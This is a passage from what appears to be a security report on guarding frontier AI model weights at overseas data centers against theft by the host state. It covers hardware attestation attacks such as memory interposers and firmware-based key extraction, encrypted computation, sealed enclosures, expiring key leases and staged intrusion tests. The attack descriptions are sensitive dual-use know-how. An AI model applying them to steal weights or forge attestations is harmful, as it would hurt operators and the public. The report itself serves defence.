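Commercial products haven't reached that point. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks that connect 72 GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues report that Blackwell still depends on the CPU's protected area to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

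Large systems also have more connections to protect, because a model that spans many GPUs sends intermediate results between them. The SL5 draft calls for encrypting these connections. On the older H100 servers that Gu and colleagues tested, Nvidia's protection worked with only one GPU at a time, which is too few for a frontier model.

Before buying a rack, an operator should ask the vendor for a written threat model. It should state whether the links between GPUs are encrypted, which functions still depend on the CPU, and what the vendor promises if someone attaches a probe. A large customer may be able to influence later designs, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop.

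### Stealing an attestation key through software

Attackers can sometimes extract a chip's secrets without physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys. Their target was EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attack required full control of the server's ordinary software and the ability to rewrite its firmware. An intruder can gain the ability to rewrite firmware remotely through the management controller, a small computer that administrators use to control a server from a distance.

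AMD had designed the keys so that old, flawed firmware could not pose as new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed *S*, and firmware of version *v* receives a value made by hashing the seed over and over:

*K*(*v*) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*)

Version 10 gets the result of 245 rounds of hashing. It can hash that once more to get version 9's value, but it can't run the function backwards to get version 11's. (The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.) Anyone who has *S* can compute the values for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

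Shen and Qin combined two flaws. The first let them run their own code on the chip's security processor by returning it to old firmware. This alone yielded only the old version's keys, as AMD had intended. The second was that AMD had blocked reading the fuses that store the seed but not writing to them, which let Shen and Qin work out the seed. One of their two methods restarts the server for each of the seed's 256 bits, which an operator that logs restarts would notice, but the other method doesn't require a restart for each bit.

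Asad and colleagues say that AMD patched the initial flaw. Shen and Qin agree that AMD's update isolated the old keys, but say the flaw is in code AMD can't change on existing chips, so an attacker can always go back to the old firmware. The first step of their attack doesn't work on AMD's two later architectures, Zen 4 and Zen 5, because these also check the decrypted firmware.

An intelligence service could therefore take the seed from a Milan server in a customs warehouse before the operator loaded any secrets, then restore the firmware and send the server on. The chip would be on the operator's approved list, and later firmware updates would not make the stolen seed useless. The simplest defense is to keep these processors off the list. For Intel servers, Sakurai suggests that the owner reset any stored platform information that someone could later use for forgery, which the operator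 can do once customs releases the machine.

Other software flaws have had similar effects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which an Intel processor failed to clear part of an internal register, which let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors verify updates to their internal code. Manufacturers accept responsibility for such flaws and usually issue a fix, but they don't do so for interposer attacks. The key server should therefore refuse any machine that lacks recent updates, even if this takes part of the site offline for a day.

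### What the key server should refuse

The key server can catch some forgeries that the attestation reports don't reveal. A healthy server requests the key only when it starts. If a request arrives in the name of a chip that is already running, either the server has restarted unnoticed or someone is using the chip's stolen attestation key. The key server should refuse the request and alert staff in either case. If 10,000 servers each restart once a month, about 330 legitimate requests arrive every day, so software has to compare them with the site's restart records.

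It should also accept requests only over the operator's own pinned connection. A forger in a government laboratory would then have to get into the site's network as well as steal a key. The connection's private keys shouldn't be in the same servers as that key, because one interposer could then expose both.

The operator can also limit how much of the model a thief can get with a single forged request. If a model runs across eight servers, the operator can encrypt each server's share of the weights under a separate key, so a thief with one chip's attestation key would get only an eighth of the model. This works only if each chip keeps the same share, since otherwise the thief could collect the rest by sending a new request each time the share changed. Many models fit on one server, and splitting them would make answers slower.

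With these rules and current updates, confidential computing protects the weights from someone who steals disks or memory modules, and from most intruders who control only the ordinary software. The operator can detect the use of a stolen attestation key, because the forged request has no matching restart. The operator can also detect an interposer left in a server if it gives keys to machines that outsiders could have opened only after examining them.

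The host could still reach the weights this way if a custodian working for it fits a device during an ordinary repair and his partner misses it. The server would then restart on schedule, pass attestation and receive its key. To protect the weights in that case, the operator would need an enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it, or a way to compute on weights without decrypting them.

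## Computing on encrypted weights and sealing the hardware

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions cryptographic computing as an alternative to confidential computing. Cryptographic computing uses the mathematics of the encryption to let a machine compute on data it can't read. If this were fast enough, a technician who opened a running server would find only ciphertext.

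### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. In a toy version, the secret key is 1001, and the owner hides each number by adding a multiple of the key. The number 3 becomes 3 + 5 × 1001 = 5008, and 4 becomes 4 + 2 × 1001 = 2006. Another computer can then multiply them without the key:

5008 × 2006 = 10,046,048

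The owner divides this by 1001 and gets the remainder 12, which is 3 × 4.

The toy version is easy to break, because someone who knows that 5008 stands for 3 can subtract 3 and factor the result. Real schemes prevent this by adding small random errors to each ciphertext. The errors grow with every multiplication and would eventually corrupt the answer, so the computer has to refresh the ciphertexts regularly, a slow step called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 of these refreshes when Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, reads an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens.

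The usual encryption scheme for language models can only add, multiply and shift numbers. A model also needs division and exponentials, so programmers replace them with polynomials that are accurate within a chosen range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, set these ranges by measuring the model on sample text. They added safety margins because later prompts may produce values outside the measured range.

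### How fast encrypted inference is

You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, published the fastest of the single-chip results below in November 2026. Their software decides automatically how to divide the encrypted work among several GPUs. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, concentrated on generating the answer, which a model does one token at a time. All the tests used Llama-3-8B:

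| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| *Cerium* | Read a 128-token prompt | One B200 / eight B200 | 241 s / 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token of the answer | GPU | Under 100 s |
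| *Cerium*, without encryption | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 0.03 s |

On one H100, the fastest encrypted method therefore takes roughly 3,000 times as long as ordinary inference. Generating text is even less practical than reading it. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours and cost about $25 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. An ordinary service generating 50 tokens a second would finish it in six seconds.

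The time FHE takes to process the prompt on one H100 fell from 370 seconds in *Cerium*, in December 2025, to 94.5 seconds less than a year later. Most of this gain came from a better way of expressing the model's arithmetic, because part of Cerium's program took about as long as before when You and colleagues ran it on one H100. If the speed kept improving fourfold every year, FHE would need about six more years to match today's ordinary inference. That pace may not hold, and ordinary inference will get faster too.

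The tests also used a small model. A terabyte holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, about 60 times as many as Llama-3-8B has. If the time grew in proportion, one H100 would need more than an hour and a half to process a short prompt.

### Most of this work protects the prompt

In all four systems, the user encrypts the prompt and the server holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights and treat them as public. Yu and colleagues try to keep the weights secret, but only from the user. The host state's intelligence service could copy the whole model if it opened one of these servers.

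This kind of FHE could still protect customers from the host. An ordinary server has to decrypt a journalist's question to answer it, whereas with FHE only the journalist's device has the key. The host would still see who used the service and when.

To protect the weights, the operator would have to encrypt them at home and send only the ciphertext abroad. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as the two common arrangements, and says the choice affects only the delay. But the delay is already the main obstacle, and encrypting the weights lengthens it.

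*Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) distinguishes multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one from multiplying two encrypted matrices. If the weights are encrypted, an unencrypted prompt allows the first kind of multiplication only in the first layer, because that layer's output is encrypted. Every later layer has to multiply encrypted data by encrypted weights. Each of these multiplications needs key switching, a computationally heavy step that multiplying by an unencrypted number avoids.

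Encrypted weights would also take up far more memory. Even unencrypted weights have to be converted into a special format for FHE, and for Llama-3-8B the converted weights took up 112 terabytes. Cerium's compiler reduced this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in them. This wouldn't work on encrypted weights, because encryption hides the patterns. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for running neural networks on encrypted data, could be extended to encrypt the weights too, but its developers left this out to keep the framework practical.

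The site also couldn't read the answers it computed. It would have to send them to a machine in the operator's home country, which would decrypt them and return the text. A host that controlled the site could send encrypted weights instead of an answer and have the home machine decrypt them. Most FHE research doesn't address this danger because it assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the agreed steps but tries to learn from what it sees. An operator abroad can't assume that, so the home machine would at least have to return only finished text and limit how much any site could request.

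### Splitting the weights between two countries

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them having access to all the data. The operator could split every weight into two random-looking shares and keep each in a different country.

Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The operator picks 62 at random as the first share, so the second must be 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which becomes 07. Each share alone says nothing about the weight, since any value from 0 to 99 would fit it equally well. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each country works alone:

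| | Share of the weight | Multiplied by 3 | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 62 | 186 | 86 |
| Country B | 45 | 135 | 35 |
| Sum, last two digits | 07 | | 21 |

The two results add up to 121. Dropping the first digit leaves 21, which is 7 × 3. The countries exchanged nothing until the end.

This gets harder if the input is also secret. If the shares of the input are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and those of the weight are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the product is

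(*w*₁ + *w*₂)(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₁*x*₂ + *w*₂*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Country A can't compute *w*₁*x*₂ because it doesn't have *x*₂, so the two sides have to exchange disguised numbers. If the prompt is public, the first layer doesn't need this exchange, but later layers still do because the first layer's result exists only as shares.

Nonlinear steps also require communication. Many networks, for example, replace negative numbers with zero, but neither country can tell from its own share (86 for country A, 35 for country B) whether the combined number is negative. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a common compromise that uses shares for the linear steps and garbled circuits, a more resource-intensive method, for the nonlinear ones.

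Measured run times are long. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, needed about five minutes per token with three computers. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Most other tests used models no larger than BERT, a much smaller language model. On a local network, BOLT took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with the smaller version of BERT, while Cerium took 8.8 seconds with FHE on eight GPUs.

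Adding more countries also slows the calculation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two to five parties raised the time for small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, even without network delay.

Distance would add much more. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system that runs MPC on two servers with one GPU each, estimates performance over a long-distance link with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Light in a fiber travels about 800 kilometers in that time. If the two sites were 6,000 kilometers apart, a message and its reply would take at least 60 milliseconds. A model with 32 layers and ten such exchanges per layer would spend 19 seconds per token waiting for messages.

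The protection also depends on the two holders not combining their shares. If one holder is the operator's own site at home, the host would have to break in there too. If both are abroad, an intelligence-sharing agreement between the two hosts could be enough to expose the model. Many of these systems also assume that every computer follows the protocol, but a server the host has altered might not.

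The operator would also need a second data center, because both holders have to take part in every calculation. If the second one is in the operator's home country, the operator could run the unencrypted model there alone, and much faster. Splitting the weights therefore makes most sense for a company that trusts no single country, including its own.

Sharing is much more useful for keys, because they are small and the operator needs them less often. With Shamir's secret sharing, the operator can give three offices one share each, so that any two can recover the key but one alone learns nothing about it. The operator could still recover the key if the host seized one office or cut off its network.

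### Running some layers at home

The operator could instead keep a few layers of the model at home and run the rest abroad without special encryption. The host could then steal only the layers abroad, but those would probably contain most of the weights.

The host could also record the numbers that leave the site for the missing layers and the numbers that come back. Each pair is an example of what those layers output for a given input. If the missing part were one matrix with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 independent examples would be enough to calculate it with ordinary algebra. Complete layers are harder to reconstruct, but a busy site would provide billions of examples for training a replacement. That would probably cost far less than training the whole model.

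Sending these numbers home also conflicts with a cap on outbound traffic. A 60-millisecond round trip would limit each user to about 16 tokens a second. If the site sent 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token, serving 100,000 users at that rate would require about 210 gigabits per second of outbound traffic, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in under 40 seconds. If the operator kept only the first layers at home, the large stream would flow into the site instead of out, but the host could still collect examples by submitting its own prompts.

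A more careful split keeps every weight on one side. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, which runs all steps that use weights on the cloud company's machines and the others, such as normalization and choosing the next token, in a protected virtual machine. This protects the user's prompt from the cloud company and the weights from the user. An operator that wanted to protect its weights from the host state would have to run the steps that use them in its own country. But those steps make up most of the computation, so the foreign site would have little left to do.

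### Hiding the weights inside a program

Program obfuscation would turn the model into a program that anyone could run but nobody could usefully reverse-engineer. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this perfectly for every program. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this weaker form if several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

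Their construction is theoretical and requires far more computation than would be practical for a language model. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular weight stays hidden. Above all, obfuscation wouldn't prevent theft, because a thief could copy the obfuscated program and run it. At best, it would make it harder for the thief to retrain the model or remove its safety training.

Practical products use the word "encrypted" for much weaker protection. *CloakLM* (2026) scrambles the order of the weights in a GPU's memory, which would slow down a thief who had only a copy of that memory. But the server needs the true order to compute, so an intelligence service that controlled the whole machine could probably find it.

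### Modules that erase their secrets

A sealed enclosure instead leaves the secrets readable inside the hardware and erases them if someone opens it. Banks and governments already keep keys in small devices that work this way. Level 4, the strictest level of FIPS 140-3, requires such a device to detect an attempt to get in from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected secrets. The device must also withstand or respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to disrupt a chip's defences. The SL5 draft requires network encryptors to meet Level 3, one level lower.

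A typical module wraps its circuit board in a mesh of very thin conducting tracks and seals it in hard resin. A small circuit constantly measures the tracks. Drilling through the resin breaks a track or connects two of them, and the circuit then wipes the memory that holds the keys. A battery keeps the circuit running when the module has no other power. Temperature sensors matter because some memory holds its contents longer when very cold, which would give a thief more time.

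The battery is a weakness, since the module has to erase its keys or lose its protection when the battery runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using a physical unclonable function, which generates the key from measurements of the enclosure. Tiny manufacturing differences give each enclosure different readings. If someone drills a hole while the power is off, the readings change, and the device can no longer produce the right key. Heat and age also change the readings slightly, so the design has to tolerate those changes and still detect a small hole.

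A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and may be enough for an unused server, but it can't stop someone from taking the weights out of a running one.

### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every place in an AI chip where secrets are readable, including the computing cores and the memory, not just the small component that stores the chip's keys. They leave the exact mechanism to each company. One possible response to tampering is for the chip to erase its sensitive data. They also want manufacturers to protect the chips throughout design and production, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass any protection added later.

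Chip designers have to include most of this before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so an operator can't add it to a chip it has already bought. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Erasing the weights may be easier than detecting the intruder. An AI server may hold a terabyte of readable weights, while a cryptographic module has to wipe only a few short keys, but GPU memory can be overwritten very quickly. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to You and colleagues. Overwriting all of that memory at full speed would therefore take about 24 milliseconds. At 700 watts, this would use less than 20 joules, which a modest set of capacitors could supply if the intruder cut the power.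 The chip would need a built-in circuit for this, because ordinary software might not respond in time.

### Sealing a whole rack

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips that can enforce agreed rules on their own use. It considers enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or something larger. It suggests that tamper-responding designs from cryptographic equipment could be adapted to AI chips, if engineers can make them fit and get the heat out.

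They also think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data center's chips without anyone noticing. That would help enforce rules about how a whole site uses its computing power, but it would help less against theft, since one server may hold the entire model.

A cryptographic card uses little power, so its heat can escape through the resin, but a rack of eight 10-kilowatt servers gives off 80 kilowatts, as much as 40 household heaters. Cooling the rack with air would require large holes in the enclosure for ducts. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, but the pipes still have to pass through the mesh, and a leak could destroy the equipment or set off the alarm.

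**Repairs.** At the repair rate assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 servers would have to open about ten sealed racks a week. If each rack held eight servers, one faulty part would shut down all eight while staff erased the keys, made the repair, checked the contents and resealed the rack. The operator could leave faulty servers in place, but about 10 percent of the site's servers would then be idle after two years. Sealing each server separately would limit each shutdown to one server but require eight times as many enclosures.

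**False alarms.** If each of the site's 1,250 racks had one false alarm a year, the site would have more than three a day. To get this down to one a week, each rack would have to average 24 years between false alarms. The host could also cause false alarms on purpose, for example by disturbing the power or shaking the floor, until the operator made the sensors less sensitive. The rack should therefore erase only its working keys and the readable weights, which the operator can replace from home. If it destroyed the chips' permanent identity keys, every false alarm could make millions of dollars of hardware useless.

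**Openings for power and data.** A sealed rack still needs a power cable and a network link, so power filters and the bandwidth cap are still necessary. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations on the chip to extract data. They suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger, previously verified blocks of code.

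There is little public evidence about sealed AI racks, and no public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a tamper-responding enclosure protecting a full rack of working AI chips against a skilled attacker. The closest recent experiment is probably the 2025 work on anti-tamper radio mentioned in connection with inspecting servers. A transmitter sends radio waves through the inside of a device, and a receiver looks for changes that would reveal an inserted probe or a moved part. This method is attractive for servers because it needs no mesh over the air openings, but moving fans also change the signal, so the system has to distinguish them from an intruder.

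### What an operator can rely on and afford

The guarantees differ in strength. A single random share reveals nothing about a weight, however much computing power the host has. The security of FHE depends on a mathematical problem that researchers believe, but have not proved, is hard. A sealed enclosure has no comparable mathematical guarantee. A certificate shows that a laboratory tested a module against the standard's requirements, but an intelligence service may know a method the laboratory didn't try.

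| Method | What its protection depends on | What is practical now |
|---|---|---|
| FHE | A mathematical problem believed to be hard | Short, sensitive prompts to small models; not secret weights |
| MPC | A proof for each share, and holders who don't collude | Splitting keys; not running a frontier model |
| Some layers at home | The difficulty of rebuilding the missing layers | Possible, but the host can collect examples for a replacement |
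| Obfuscation | Mathematical problems believed to be hard | Nothing for a language model |
| Sealed key module | Engineering and laboratory tests | Available for the site's most important keys |
| Sealed AI rack | Engineering, with little public testing | Worth requesting from manufacturers, but not yet something to rely on |

Fully homomorphic encryption is closest to practical use for simple tasks. You et al. ran the smaller version of BERT on encrypted text in 15 seconds on one H100, which would cost about one cent at $3 an hour. An operator could use a model of that size to sort documents that a customer wants to keep secret from the host state.

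To protect the weights, the operator should start by using sealed modules to store the keys that never need to leave them. These include the private keys for the pinned connection home, which shouldn't be in the same servers as the attestation keys. An intruder who controlled the machine attached to a module might still be able to send requests through it.

A sealed module can't protect the key to the weights in the same way. Whether the module decrypts the weights itself and passes them to the server or gives the server the key, the server ends up with readable weights. Until manufacturers sell AI chips that can detect tampering and erase their own memory, an intelligence service that can work on a running server undisturbed might still be able to steal the model. An operator that can't accept that risk for its newest model should keep that model in its home country.

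## Detecting intrusion and withdrawing the keys

AI chips that erase their own memory when someone opens them aren't yet on sale, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for processors that resist the memory attacks. An operator that runs a closed model abroad therefore has to notice an intruder quickly and withdraw the site's keys. But most signs of intrusion also have ordinary causes, and every false alarm interrupts the service.

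### Which signs count

| Sign | Common innocent cause | What an intruder may have done | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link drops for a few seconds | Carrier maintenance | Inserted equipment into the line, as possibly happened to jabber.ru | Ask the carrier for its records and check the site's public certificate from outside |
| A server restarts unexpectedly | A software crash or power fault | Switched it off to fit a device | Withhold its key until staff have checked the camera recording |
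| The memory's speed or serial numbers change | A repair or firmware update | Fitted an interposer | Take the server out of use and open it |
| A rack seal is broken | A careless repair | Opened the rack | Erase the rack's keys and examine its servers |
| A camera stops recording | A failed recorder | Hidden a visit | Send two custodians and treat the racks as unobserved |

The memory's speed is on the list because researchers lowered it to carry out the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. *From WireTap to TEE.fail* explains that they reprogrammed the memory modules to run far below their factory speed so that old, cheap equipment could record the traffic. An intelligence service could afford faster equipment and leave the speed unchanged, so a normal reading doesn't rule out tampering.

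Updates can also look like tampering. The open-source tool Keylime repeatedly checks the software on a group of machines and sends a warning when one fails. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail these checks. The operator can avoid this by adding each update to the approved list before installing it.

Two weak signs of intrusion can together justify a strong response. Suppose a hall has 400 servers, each restarts once a month, and one restart in ten is unplanned. If a camera in the hall fails for ten minutes every week, an innocent unplanned restart will happen during an outage about once every two years. That is rare enough for the operator to stop the hall and examine the server each time.

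Anyone on duty, at the site or abroad, should be able to order the keys erased, because a mistaken erasure only interrupts service. Restoring the keys should require two people in the home country. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote for AI companies in general, let either the chief security officer or the site's security manager approve a facility for use. For a site abroad, the chief security officer is the better choice, because the host state can pressure a manager who lives there.

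### Keys that expire

Staff may take hours to agree that something is wrong. A key lease removes the need for a decision, because the server loses its key unless the operator keeps renewing it. With a 10-minute lease, it could work like this:

1. The server starts, passes attestation and receives the key to the weights, with permission to use it for ten minutes.
2. Every minute, the key server at home requests a fresh attestation report.
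3. The key server checks the report, the door and rack sensors, and the list of planned repairs. If they agree, it extends the lease to ten minutes again.
4. If the lease runs out, the server erases the key and overwrites the readable weights. If a rack sensor trips, the server does this immediately, without waiting for a message from abroad.
5. To resume work, the server has to restart, pass attestation and ask for the key again.

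*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, has a safeguard that would help with the last step. It creates a new key pair at every start, so a restarted machine can't reuse its earlier approval. A separate counter service rejects copies restored from a saved state.

The countdown must run on hardware that an intruder can't pause. Someone who controls a server's ordinary software can pause a confidential virtual machine, which also stops any timer inside it and leaves the key in memory. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) proposes putting the timer inside the AI chip's package. The paper aims to stop smuggled chips from working in countries under export controls, and it tests only the timing of the messages, in simulation.

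In that design, a chip whose lease runs out stops computing but keeps its keys, because if it erased them, a few late replies would permanently disable a chip that nobody had tampered with. But the weights would stay readable in the halted chip's memory, so the operator's chips would also have to erase the weights and the key that decrypts them.

Rajaraman and colleagues also count late or missing replies. They flag a chip that misses 9 of its last 1,000 checks. A healthy chip that randomly misses one check in a thousand would do this about once in a million such periods. But at one check a minute, a half-hour network outage would make every server at the site miss 30 in a row. The operator should therefore look for a server that misses checks while its neighbours pass.

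*ESAU* (2026) finds no practical standard in earlier research for the interval between checks, and notes that Keylime checks every two seconds by default. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of AI servers owned by strangers that rechecks each machine only about every 72 minutes.

That network also ties each virtual machine to one internet address. If the address changes for any reason, the machine's disk becomes permanently inaccessible. An operator abroad shouldn't copy this rule if a local carrier assigns its addresses, because the carrier could disable the whole site by changing them.

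### What a 10-minute lease costs

Suppose the link home fails twice a month, for 30 minutes each time, while local customers can still reach the site. Reading a terabyte of weights from disk at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, but the servers also have to restart, pass attestation and load their software. Assume all these steps together take 20 minutes, and that staff abroad need another 40 minutes to check the camera recordings and door logs before they release any keys.

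If an outage of *O* minutes outlasts a lease of *L* minutes and recovery takes *R* minutes, service is lost for (*O* − *L*) + *R* minutes. A 30-minute outage with a 10-minute lease and a 60-minute recovery therefore interrupts service for 30 − 10 + 60 = 80 minutes. Two such outages interrupt it for 160 minutes, or 0.37 percent of a 30-day month.

The result depends mostly on how many outages last longer than the lease. The table adds 20 brief interruptions of three minutes each:

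| Lease | Lost to two 30-minute outages | Lost to twenty 3-minute outages | Share of the month | How long weights stay readable after the link is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 176 minutes | 1,220 minutes | 3.2% | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 160 minutes | None | 0.37% | Up to 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | None | None | None | Up to 60 minutes |

The host can use the lease to shut the site down. If it cut the link for 11 minutes twice a day, the operator would lose about two hours of service, or 8.5 percent of the day. The host could also cut the power, but a broken cable is easier to explain as an accident. Renewal messages are tiny, so a slow satellite link could carry them if the host allows one.

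After several such outages, somebody will propose a longer lease. The proposal is worth considering, since Thiergart and colleagues count availability as a security goal alongside secrecy. But the same two people who can restore keys should decide whether to accept it. Otherwise the host could get a longer lease by repeatedly cutting the link.

A lease alone also doesn't stop an intruder who leaves the link working, because a server with a probe attached to its memory can keep passing attestation and renewing its key for months. The key server therefore has to check the doors, racks and cameras before each renewal. The sensors should sign their reports and include a fresh random number in each one, so that an intruder can't replay an earlier "all clear" report.

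### Comparing the lease with the time an attack takes

TEE.fail appears to be faster than WireTap, which took up to 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, while the press account that Briefly relayed and Schneier quotes gives three. The account mentions fitting the device and taking over the operating system, but it is unclear which steps the three minutes include. Chuang and colleagues, who built the attack, give no time in their 2026 conference poster.

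Their description suggests that three minutes is too short for the whole attack. The device monitors only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules before these protections will run, so the researchers had to work out which addresses used that channel and alter the operating system to place the data there. Three minutes may be enough to record the signature if someone has already prepared the server. An operator should still plan for three minutes, because an intelligence service could practise on an identical machine.

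A 10-minute lease doesn't prevent even a 15-minute attack, because the intruder is after the processor's attestation key, which remains valid when the lease expires. Briefly reports that he doesn't need to reconnect the device afterwards. The lease helps because switching off the server interrupts its renewals, so staff abroad know that it was off and for how long. They can then refuse it a key until a custodian has examined it. If they can't account for the time, they should remove its processor from the approved list.

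*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls such attacks "loud" because several people have to bring equipment past the guards, install it and collect the data, and one of them may talk. This is less reassuring when the guards and the intruders may work for the same state.

### What seized servers gave up

Police seizures of VPN servers show what an unprepared company can lose. VPN companies send their customers' internet traffic through encrypted tunnels to their own servers. On 24 June 2021, according to CyberInsider's *Windscribe VPN security breach servers seized*, monitoring at the VPN company Windscribe showed that two servers in Ukraine had gone offline, and the authorities had seized them.

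Windscribe said it kept no records of its users' activity. But TechRadar's *Windscribe VPN servers seized by authorities were not encrypted* reports that the disks were unencrypted and held a server certificate with its private key. Anyone with that key could pose as a Windscribe server and decrypt the traffic passing through it. The company finished replacing its certificates on 20 July, according to AIN.UA's *Ukrainian authorities seize Windscribe VPN servers* (2021), so the seized key was usable for 26 days.

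In a follow-up article, *Ukrainian server seizure*, the company's founder, Sak (2021), says that to repair the flaw, Windscribe now keeps keys only in memory and gives each data center its own 90-day certificate. He says the flaw had exposed customers who set up their own connections, but not those who used Windscribe's apps.

Windscribe says the Dutch authorities seized another of its servers in February 2026 and would find only a standard installation of the Ubuntu operating system on it. CyberInsider's *Windscribe alleges warrantless seizure of VPN server by Dutch authorities* notes that the Dutch police had not confirmed the seizure. In TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* (2026), security researcher John Scott-Railton warns that police commonly have equipment for removing a server without cutting its power. Sak had already accepted that a government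 agency could copy the memory of a running server.

Other companies' claims are harder to judge because, as Sak points out, a company that has lost a key can still truthfully report that it lost no customer data. When Turkish authorities seized an ExpressVPN server in 2017, they found no useful logs. Sak argues that they must still have obtained its private keys, because ExpressVPN did not announce memory-only servers until two years later. He runs a competitor, and ExpressVPN disputes how serious the weakness was.

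Seizing an AI server could expose more than seizing a VPN server, because its memory holds the model while it runs. A team that wheeled one away with its power on would break the link and have at most ten minutes before the lease ran out. A rack sensor would cut that time to seconds.

### Erasing data during an official search

Erasing a server that officials are searching may be a crime. In England it can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. India's 2023 penal code provides for up to three years in prison for destroying an electronic record to keep it out of evidence.

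Such offences usually depend on intent, so a lease that expires whenever the link fails is easier to defend than erasure by hand. But if officers disconnect the site and order the staff to preserve everything, a court may ask why nobody stopped the countdown, and it may not accept the defence that the operator designed the system so that nobody at the site could stop it. The police can also arrest a local manager for a decision that someone made abroad.

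The operator can reduce this risk by explaining the automatic erasure to the host before the site opens and writing it into the investment agreement. It should also keep records a court might reasonably want, such as customer accounts and access logs, in a place the erasure doesn't affect. If the host's law forbids automatic erasure, the operator shouldn't run its newest model there.

### Weights that have already left

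Withdrawing a key protects only data an intruder can't already read. If he finishes copying the weights at 2:00 and the lease expires at 2:10, he keeps a working model. The same is true if he has copied an encrypted disk and its key. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes the inability to recall released data as a general limitation of attestation-based systems and an open research problem.

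After a probable theft, the operator should assume that the thief can run the model without its safety training. The operator can still protect the next model by encrypting it under new keys, replacing the site's connection keys and keeping the new weights out of the country until investigators know what happened.

### Testing the defences

The operator can pay a security firm to stage an inspection. The visitors arrive with plausible papers, ask to see a server hall and try to spend a few minutes alone behind a rack. The operator then records how long someone abroad took to learn of the visit, and whether the staff later found the rack the visitors had opened. Posing as a public official is illegal in many countries, so the visitors should claim to come from a supplier or an insurer, unless the real fire brigade agrees to take part.

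A second test checks the inspectors at the loading dock. The operator has a laboratory add a harmless part to 20 power supplies and sends them through customs with a normal delivery. If the inspectors find 14, their estimated recognition rate is 70 percent, but with so few samples the true rate could be from 46 to 88 percent. Even if they find all 20, it could be as low as 83 percent. Someone in the operator's home country has to keep a list of the altered power supplies so that none stays in a working server.

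To test the lease, engineers can load random data in place of the weights, unplug the link without warning, and search the memory for that data ten minutes later. The test also measures the recovery time, previously assumed to be one hour. Another tester can request a key in the name of a server that is already running, and the key server should refuse the request.

### When to remove a model from the site

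After a seizure, Windscribe's policy is to shut down all its servers in that location. An AI operator has far more invested in a site and will be tempted to explain each incident away, so it should set its conditions for withdrawal before opening:

| Event | What the operator removes | When it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find an implant, or someone uses a stolen attestation key | The newest model, immediately | Investigators know how it happened and the operator has fixed the weakness |
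| Officials enter a closed room and then prevent staff from examining it | All closed models | The operator has examined or replaced the hardware |
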